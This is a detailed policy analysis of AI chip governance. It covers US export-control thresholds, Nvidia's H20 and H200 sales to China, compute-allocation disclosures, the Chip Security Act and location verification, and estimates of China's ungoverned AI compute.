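The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines it as:

TPP = Σ (2 × M × b)

Here M is a processing unit's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Each step counts as two operations, and the sum covers all the processing units on the chip. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because it is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long.

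A chip's TPP is the highest value calculated across its number formats. Because Nvidia's Rubin has fast 8-bit arithmetic, its TPP is at least 2.2 times the value calculated from its 16-bit speed alone.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A density threshold covers small, advanced chips that are individually slow but that a buyer could combine. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 19. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive.

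The size of a chip's memory limits how large a model it can hold, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, often limits how fast it can run a model. The speed of the links between chips determines how well many chips work together.

The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, applied only to chips with both fast arithmetic and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but reduced its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. According to IFP, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. The rule in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones that do not depend on link speed.

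Dropping the link-speed test means a maker can no longer escape control by slowing a chip's links. But it also means that a chip with slow enough arithmetic can have links of any speed without being controlled.

### The export cutoffs in late 2026

The table shows the main cutoffs. Both performance tiers exempt chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming hardware is exempt.

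| Cutoff | What it covers | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Upper performance tier | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | The fastest chips, and smaller ones that use similar technology |
| Lower performance tier | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Slowed-down versions of fast chips |
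| Separate memory | High-bandwidth memory above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre | Parts for AI chips made in China |
| Foundry presumption | Advanced chips with 30 billion transistors or more, unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for them | AI chips ordered through intermediaries |
| Sales to China | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Newer chips, which stay above the limits |
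| Remote access | Data centres providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries | Chinese companies renting chips abroad |

The foundry presumption is based on transistor count because a factory may not know what a customer's chip will do, but can estimate the count from the chip's area and manufacturing process. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced AI chip dies from TSMC. A rule in November 2026 narrowed the ways a factory can overcome the presumption when no approved or authorised designer has vouched for the chip.

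Until January 2026, the US government presumed it would refuse a licence for any controlled AI chip going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below both limits for sales to China. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is much closer to the limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 gigabytes a second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Blackwell chips have about 2.5 times the H100's speed and a TPP near 40,000, well above the limit.

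A chip below the limits must also meet other conditions. It must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China may not exceed half the total shipped to US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to JD Supra, the US government takes a 25% fee on the sales.

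Few H200 chips reached China at first. A US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

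Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, enough for two simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A case-by-case policy can therefore let through enough compute for a large run in one quarter, even if it seems to permit very little for most of the year.

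The remote-access cutoff took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such customers more than 12 million TPP. About 760 H100s provide that much, and they could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips among sites that work as one.

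### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the lower performance tier. The TPP cutoff is 2,400, and a chip below it is exempt from control only if its density is under 3.2. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its density is about 2.9 because its die is as large as the H100's.

For pretraining, an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so matching 29,000 H100s would take roughly 195,000 H20s at the same utilisation. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. IFP finds that the order contained more than six times as many chips as Colossus, then the largest AI cluster in the world. In training speed, however, the order equalled only about 190,000 H100e, close to the size of Colossus. That would still be enough for six simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

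At about $12,300 each, 195,000 H20s would cost $2.4 billion, while 29,000 H100s at $40,000 each would cost about $1.2 billion. The cutoff would therefore roughly double the chip cost of such a run, and the larger cluster would also need more space, power and maintenance, but a state could afford these costs.

The figure of 0.15 H100e greatly understates what the H20 can do when running a finished model. To produce each token for one user, a chip must read every parameter the model is using, but it performs only about two operations with each. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory and the H100 reads 3,350. If a model has 40 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the H20 can read them all 100 times a second and the H100 84 times. The arithmetic for 100 tokens a second uses less than 3% of the H20's 8-bit speed. The ratio of 100 to 84 agrees with IFP's figure that the H20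 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

The H20 loses this advantage when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A chip can serve several users each time it reads the parameters, so adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. The H20 is also much slower at processing a long prompt, because a chip can handle many of the prompt's tokens at once, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck.

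Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, so the H20 is more useful for modern training than its TPP implies. In the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, utilisation fell to 10% in the second stage and the run needed 73,000 H100s. The H20's arithmetic is slow relative to its memory, so less of its arithmetic capacity would sit idle during inference. If it could maintain 40% utilisation in both stages, the run would still need 195,000 H20s, which is 2.7 times the number of H100s, compared with 6.7 times for pretraining alone.

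IFP proposed two ways to control such chips. The government could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with memory that it already controls when sold separately, which would need no new thresholds. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the cutoffs, which would be easier to adjust. The January 2026 rule uses memory bandwidth only to decide which licence applications receive lenient review, and the performance tiers still have no bandwidth limit.

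The government stopped the H20 sales by other means. Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it the exports violated a restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers. IFP had calculated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the order over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume them.

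### How low a cutoff would have to go

A low cutoff requires governance features on many harmless devices, while a high one exempts chips that a determined actor can pool. Chipmakers aim for the highest performance that avoids control, so a regulator should expect a supply of chips just below any cutoff. The table shows how many such chips would match 29,000 H100s. The last row represents an ordinary new laptop. Microsoft requires "Copilot+" laptops to have AI processors that can perform at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 320.

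| Cutoff (TPP) | Speed in H100e | Chips at the cutoff that match 29,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 1.33 | 22,000 |
| 4,800 | 0.30 | 95,000 |
| 2,400 | 0.15 | 191,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 286,000 |
| 320 | 0.02 | 1.4 million |

If an actor can gather n chips below the cutoff, and they work together with efficiency η, the cutoff has to be no higher than:

TPP = 15,800 × N / (ηn)

Here N is the number of H100s that the run needs. If N is 29,000 and there is no loss of efficiency, the cutoff could be about 4,600 for an actor that can gather 100,000 chips, but only 460 for one that can gather a million. The regulator therefore needs to know how many chips someone could buy unnoticed, which isn't listed on a chip's data sheet.

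The efficiency η varies greatly among chips with the same TPP. H20s work well together because they have fast links and plenty of memory. Gaming cards have less memory and slower links, and those in people's homes are also connected to each other only through slow internet connections. A single TPP cutoff could therefore be too high for data-centre chips and unnecessarily low for gaming cards.

This is a good reason for the US to exempt chips based on how their makers design and market them. But the exemption depends partly on the maker's description, and nothing physically prevents a buyer from putting gaming cards in a data centre. A test based on memory and link speed would be harder to get around.

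Phones and home computers are a much weaker threat. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of them, or 400 to 800 million devices if about eight billion are in use. The number is so large because delays between devices and their limited memory make each one far less useful than its raw speed suggests, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

That estimate will not hold indefinitely. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed sixfold a year, and the savings carried over to such small devices, matching the same model after two years would take only 11 to 22 million of them. Many popular apps run on more devices than that. Plan A would slow this decline by restricting algorithmic research.

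Growth in consumer hardware also makes the estimate less reliable. Plan A suggests that if consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap its production and let makers trade permits, or have makers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, which would exempt them from the cap. At present growth rates, consumer hardware would reach that level in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could bring the date forward. Designing chips that cannot train AI may be difficult because people increasingly want to run AI models on their own devices, and running a model uses much of the same arithmetic as training one.

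### Fixed and moving cutoffs

Governments have changed export cutoffs for computers many times. In 2006 the United States replaced its performance measure, following an agreement among the countries that coordinate such controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). In 2016 it raised the threshold for high-performance computers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*).

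Raising a cutoff makes sense when ordinary products become faster and the danger stays at the same relative level, because a fixed cutoff would eventually cover devices that nobody wants to control. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a cutoff for AI training.

Suppose a regulator starts with a TPP cutoff of 4,800 and lowers it to match a sixfold annual saving in training compute, while laptops start at a TPP of 320 and become 1.35 times as fast each year. The cutoff would reach ordinary laptops after about 16 months, or 23 months if the saving is only threefold. Long before then, a regulator would do better to limit how many chips a buyer can gather, for example by registering sales of data-centre chips, than to keep lowering the cutoff.

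A regulator that only wants to keep a rival behind can let the cutoff rise as the leaders' chips improve. The January 2026 limits fit this aim because they allow sales of the H200 but still restrict the newer Blackwell chips. They are unsuited to preventing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because fewer than 29,000 chips at the TPP limit would be enough for one.

Changing a cutoff also takes time. After the October 2023 revision, ST&R's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* quoted press reports that updates were expected at least annually. But the H800 had already been on sale for months before that revision, and Nvidia later sold about a million H20s in China before the 2025 halt, according to IFP. Buyers also stockpile when they expect a restriction. IFP reports that plans to control high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the controls took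 effect, and Huawei used the time to acquire a year's supply.

A published schedule gives chip designers more certainty, which matters because a new chip takes years to develop. The foundry presumption already has one, under which the transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A schedule that lowered the limit would give buyers a reason to stockpile chips, but this one raises it.

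For governance features built into silicon, a cutoff that starts too low is safer than one that starts too high, because lowering the cutoff later doesn't add the feature to chips already sold without it. If the cutoff is raised later, makers can leave the feature off new chips, and the main loss is the money already spent.

A rule can also weaken chipmakers' incentive to design chips just below its cutoff. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia could not create a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 solely for China and qualify for lenient review, because the chip would not have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The rule also caps sales at half of US sales, so a chip with no US sales could not be sold to China. IFP suggests loosening export restrictions on chips that can verify their location, which would give makers a commercial reason to add the feature.

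## Covering only the chips of particular developers or adversaries

Covering only the chips of particular developers or adversaries would work if few actors can train frontier models, outsiders know where those actors' clusters are, and nobody else could quickly assemble a replacement cluster.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100 equivalents, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

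*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of about 500 systems, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its sample and China had 15%. The study's figure for China is hard to compare with Epoch AI's. The study grouped systems by location, and its sample covered only part of the world's capacity, whereas Epoch AI groups chips by owner and leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

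Frontier developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI has therefore also estimated how much compute the five best-supplied developers use. The table compares these estimates with the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure for Meta's laboratory is based on Epoch AI's rough assumption that the laboratory uses half of the compute Meta owns.

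| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | Simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million | Up to 68 | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 58 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | At least 34 | An OpenAI memo and one large known campus |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | About 34 | A guess at its share of Meta's chips |
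| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 20 to 24 | Two well-documented sites |

These add up to about 6.4 million H100e, or 40% of the 16 million that were probably running at the time. Epoch AI concludes, more cautiously, that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute. A rule covering only those five would have left more than 8 million H100e ungoverned, enough for over 270 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips alone therefore do not explain why so few companies train at the frontier, and expertise and research budgets probably matter more.

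Some of the ungoverned compute would belong to the developers' own parent companies. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A rule would have to cover the whole company, because if it covered Google DeepMind but not the rest of Google, the parent would keep over 2 million H100e that it could reassign to a training run.

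Covering the five large owners would reach more chips than covering the five developers, because it would include the chips the owners rent to others. It would leave out less than 6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned about 1 million of the H100e left out, and most of the rest belonged to xAI, smaller cloud companies and businesses with their own chips.

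### Are the clusters known?

Researchers can locate some developers' compute much better than others'. xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, probably more than three-quarters of what the company used. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, but it also rented many chips from Amazon and Google at other sites. Even the total amount of compute used by Google DeepMind and Meta is uncertain.

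This is a smaller problem for the US government than for outside researchers, because the government could order American cloud companies to identify their large customers. It has no such power over companies in China, and the ownership figures also leave out those companies' rented and smuggled chips.

### Renting, buying or seizing a replacement

Renting is probably the fastest way to get a large cluster. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

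A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only a tenth as much, but would have to find a company with chips to spare. Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 as supply tightened. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that before Nvidia allocates any chips to neoclouds, it wants to know who their customers are and how much capacity each needs. Nvidia can also take the chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia may therefore already hold much of the information a regulator would need to spot a new frontier developer.

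Buying takes longer, but perhaps not much longer. About 12,000 Blackwell chips could complete the run in 100 days, and at $33,000 to $42,000 each they would cost $400 million to $500 million. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave said that installing hardware took about three months after delivery. By the end of the year, it took weeks. A buyer with a suitable building and enough power could be ready soon after delivery, although it might have to wait behind larger customers for the chips.

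A state can also take chips within its reach. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. At one H100e each, that is enough for 20 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Beijing had not approved large imports but could still do so. According to the same report, several Chinese internet companies had each recently obtained about 10,000 H200s. No single purchase would be enough for one of these runs, but a government could reach the required number by making three of the companies pool their chips.

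The existing clusters are therefore hardest to replace for an actor that chip sellers and cloud companies refuse to serve. An ordinary American company with half a billion dollars would face delays and high prices, and a government can use powers that no company has.

### Disclosures by frontier companies

The AI Futures Project, which also proposed Plan A, wants to start with the leading developers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports. The aim is "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

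Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* in which a company would log every job on all the compute it uses, recording the chip type, the hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents they started. The company would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100e, estimate how many chips sat idle, and sort the jobs by whether they made its AI more capable. Work that improved both capability and safety would count as capability research.

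The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen propose including the reports first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

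In their example, an unrestricted company uses 66% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. Under pacing, capability research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. The company could therefore keep using its chips and earning money from them while it slowed down.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure could not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, OpenAI could have hidden about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

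That accuracy is too poor to rule out a particular training run, but good enough to verify a large slowdown. If a company that had used 66% for capability research reported 20% but actually used 26%, it would still have cut that share by three-fifths.

However, a percentage limit would lose its effect as the company's compute grew. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company that cut capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute would be using as much compute for that research as before after about ten months. A lasting slowdown would need a limit in H100e or a percentage that fell over time.

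Lifland prefers limits on research compute to delays in training runs alone. If only the runs stopped, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, which would accumulate until training resumed and then produce a sudden jump in capability. Meanwhile, China might steal them. To the extent that others depend on the leaders' discoveries, limits on five companies' research could also help the limits on other actors' chips remain effective for longer.

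The most obvious way around the scheme is to use compute that auditors don't know about. Auditors have to check both that a company divides its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. A company might pay someone else to run its experiments, or do research with a competitor's publicly available model. Dean and Larsen especially worry about outside compute and misclassified research, because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They want companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

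The logs would also lack transcripts for customers who have asked the company to retain no data, so auditors would have less evidence that this work was for customers. Signed meters on the chips, if anyone builds them, could confirm the total amount of computation but not its purpose.

### Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, targets adversaries rather than developers. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the original bill required exporters to put "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips and to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. It covered two export classes, 3A090 and 4A090, which include the chips above the US performance cutoffs and the computers that contain them.

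The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip had been illegally diverted, as far as practicable with techniques available at enactment. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

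Periodic on-site audits would count as a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text does not require these audits to be random or unannounced, so an owner might move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the department could presumably still require surprise visits.

The bill aims to detect smuggling and would not disable smuggled chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). A chip smuggled to China would therefore keep working even after an inspector noticed it was missing.

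Congress had not passed the Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate would include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was due within days.

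The details could still change what the Act achieves. Huizenga (2026), a Michigan representative, offered an amendment to the House defence bill that would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms. It covers how to verify whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip as well as whether someone has diverted it, which would extend the assessment to remote users.

### The dispute over feasibility

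When Cotton introduced the bill, its supporters said that the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

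Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The company can evidently check the location of recent chips whose owners cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues, however, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in data centres whose ownership and use may be unclear. This is mainly an argument that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

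Nobody has shown that the checks would still work if a chip's owner attacked the hardware. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, then use that key to answer checks from an approved country while the chip runs elsewhere. They propose recognising each chip by its own physical characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

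### What CSET found

The most detailed comparison of ways to locate exported chips is a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study compares inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation. The geolocation methods included satellite positioning, inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and timing its signals to trusted servers.

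CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

Faisal describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the Commerce Department accepted ordinary inventory software, exporters could comply with a method that CSET considers insecure. CSET recommends that the department initially accept any method that meets all four criteria.

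The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two acceptable methods. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

According to Feldgoise, location checks can give investigators leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and can force smugglers to spend money on evading the checks. No one can know how much smuggling this would deter, and Feldgoise does not expect any enforcement system to stop it completely.

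A lead on missing chips can be valuable even if the chips keep working. A smuggling ring that delivers 2,500 H100s a month to one buyer would take nearly a year to supply the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a check exposes the ring after three months and the seller cuts it off, the buyer has 7,500 chips, and the same run would take almost 13 months. The buyer could look for another ring, but would have lost time.

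This requires frequent checks. If audits were annual, the ring could deliver all the chips before anyone noticed. A buyer that diverted an entire cluster at once could even finish a 100-day training run before the next audit.

### Which chips the Act would reach

The Act's reach depends on where a chip goes as well as how fast it is. The table applies the March 2026 wording.

| Chips | Would the Act cover them? |
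|---|---|
| Advanced US chips exported after the requirement begins | Yes |
| Advanced US chips already abroad | Apparently only if someone re-exports or transfers them |
| Chips sold and used in the United States | No |
| Chips that Chinese companies design and make for their own market | No |
| Chips below the export cutoffs | No |

About 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, leaving about 18% for other countries. If this pattern continued, the Act could cover roughly that 18% of new compute, plus whatever the United States licenses for sale to China.

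The one-year deadline would also let many chips through. If the world's stock doubled from 40 million to 80 million H100e during 2027, other countries would receive about 7 million H100e before the requirement had to take effect. The department could act sooner, or persuade owners to install location software on chips they already had.

Even perfect location checks would come too late to prevent China from doing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for more than 30 such runs at once. Huawei had also overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute by rated speed, and location checks on American chips don't cover Huawei's. The Act could still slow the growth of China's compute and so help preserve a US lead.

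The Act would be more effective against an actor that has few chips and no domestic manufacturer. Such an actor would have to import, smuggle or rent chips, and the Act would make smuggling riskier. The actor could still rent chips wherever the November 2026 remote-access rule does not apply, and data centres already above that rule's limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

### New entrants

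A list of frontier developers can go out of date quickly. A rule that named the leading developers of early 2023 would have missed xAI, which did not yet exist but two years later trained the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Concentration may increase, but such a list could still leave more compute uncovered. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share would double from 20% to 40% in two and a half years, but the stock would grow almost 16-fold. If it started at 16 million H100e, the amount outside the two companies would rise from 13 million to about 150 million, giving anyone who wanted to start a rival project far more chips to choose from.

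The usual remedy is to define targets by size. For example, a rule could apply to any company that owns or rents more than 10,000 H100e, including its affiliates, so new entrants would come under it as they grew. To enforce even this narrow rule, though, a regulator would need sales and rental records from nearly everyone who supplies chips, including many who serve no frontier developer.

### Displacement to uncovered owners

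If a rule covers only certain owners, forbidden work can move to chips owned by others. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, company records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. A rule that covered only China's leading AI companies would miss chips that a university bought, even if one of those companies later used them.

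Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will circumvent any single point of control. It says the grey market for chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and that developers are adapting their algorithms to scarcity.

A control that can be circumvented still constrains training if the alternative supplies too few chips. An actor that replaces 100,000 governed H100s with 5,000 ungoverned ones cannot train the models it could before, at least until algorithms improve. But moving to another large company's cloud can undo the whole restriction. Seferis and Fist's proposal that cloud providers share reports on large jobs would help prevent this, as would counting all the compute a developer uses, whoever owns it.

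The Chip Security Act deals with displacement better than a list of companies does, because its requirements attach to the chip and would apply equally whether it is exported to a university, a neocloud or a reseller. The Act would not address buyers switching to Chinese chips.

### Targets chosen on outdated information

Even good estimates can be months old when a regulator uses them. Epoch AI's figures for the five developers describe the end of 2025 but came out in May 2026, after Anthropic had agreed to rent Colossus 1. A regulator relying on them would have counted Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e as xAI's. The chips had not moved or changed owners, so neither a location check nor an ownership registry would have revealed the new user.

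Disclosures every two weeks would be much more current, but they depend on the company's cooperation, so they suit domestic developers better than adversaries. A hostile state will probably react to being targeted by hiding its purchases, as Huawei allegedly did with its orders from TSMC. The original list of suspects therefore becomes less useful the longer a targeted rule is in force.

A regulator can reduce this risk by leaving a wide margin. Suppose a rule is meant to keep a state below 29,000 ungoverned H100s. If intelligence suggests that the state has 10,000, the rule fails if the true number is three times as high. If the rule keeps the estimate below 3,000 instead, it could tolerate an error of more than ninefold. That wider margin requires governing more of the channels through which the state might obtain chips, including many buyers with no connection to it.

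## How much ungoverned compute a state could assemble

China is the only state with large sources of AI chips outside US control. Its developers use legally purchased chips, smuggled chips, chips made by Chinese companies, and chips rented in foreign data centres. Published totals often mix these sources or count the same chips twice, so it is safer to estimate each source separately and add the results.

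### Legal purchases

Chinese companies held between 1.0 and 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The lower figure comes from ownership data and is just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e. The higher figure is derived from Epoch AI's smuggling study, whose median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, about a third of all the compute in China.

Nvidia's H20s make up about 220,000 H100e of the legal stock, and much of the rest is Huawei's. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs alone come to about 690,000 H100e.

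Licensed sales of Nvidia's Hopper chips probably added about 80,000 H100e in 2026. A looser export policy could make the total much larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of compute that its own chipmakers could not match until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Chinese production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will ship that year. The table breaks down the estimate by the memory each chip uses. Its last column assumes that an Ascend 950 is half as fast as an H100.

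| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production more than the processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) a year, though not all of them would work. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, which is probably why Huawei cut the two dies in each chip from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950.

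Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. If it then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100 equivalents, enough for almost eight simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

Other estimates for 2026 are lower. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an IFP range that converts to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100e. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a Huawei plan for up to 1.6 million dies, some of them from inventory. Since the 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, that would make up to 800,000 chips.

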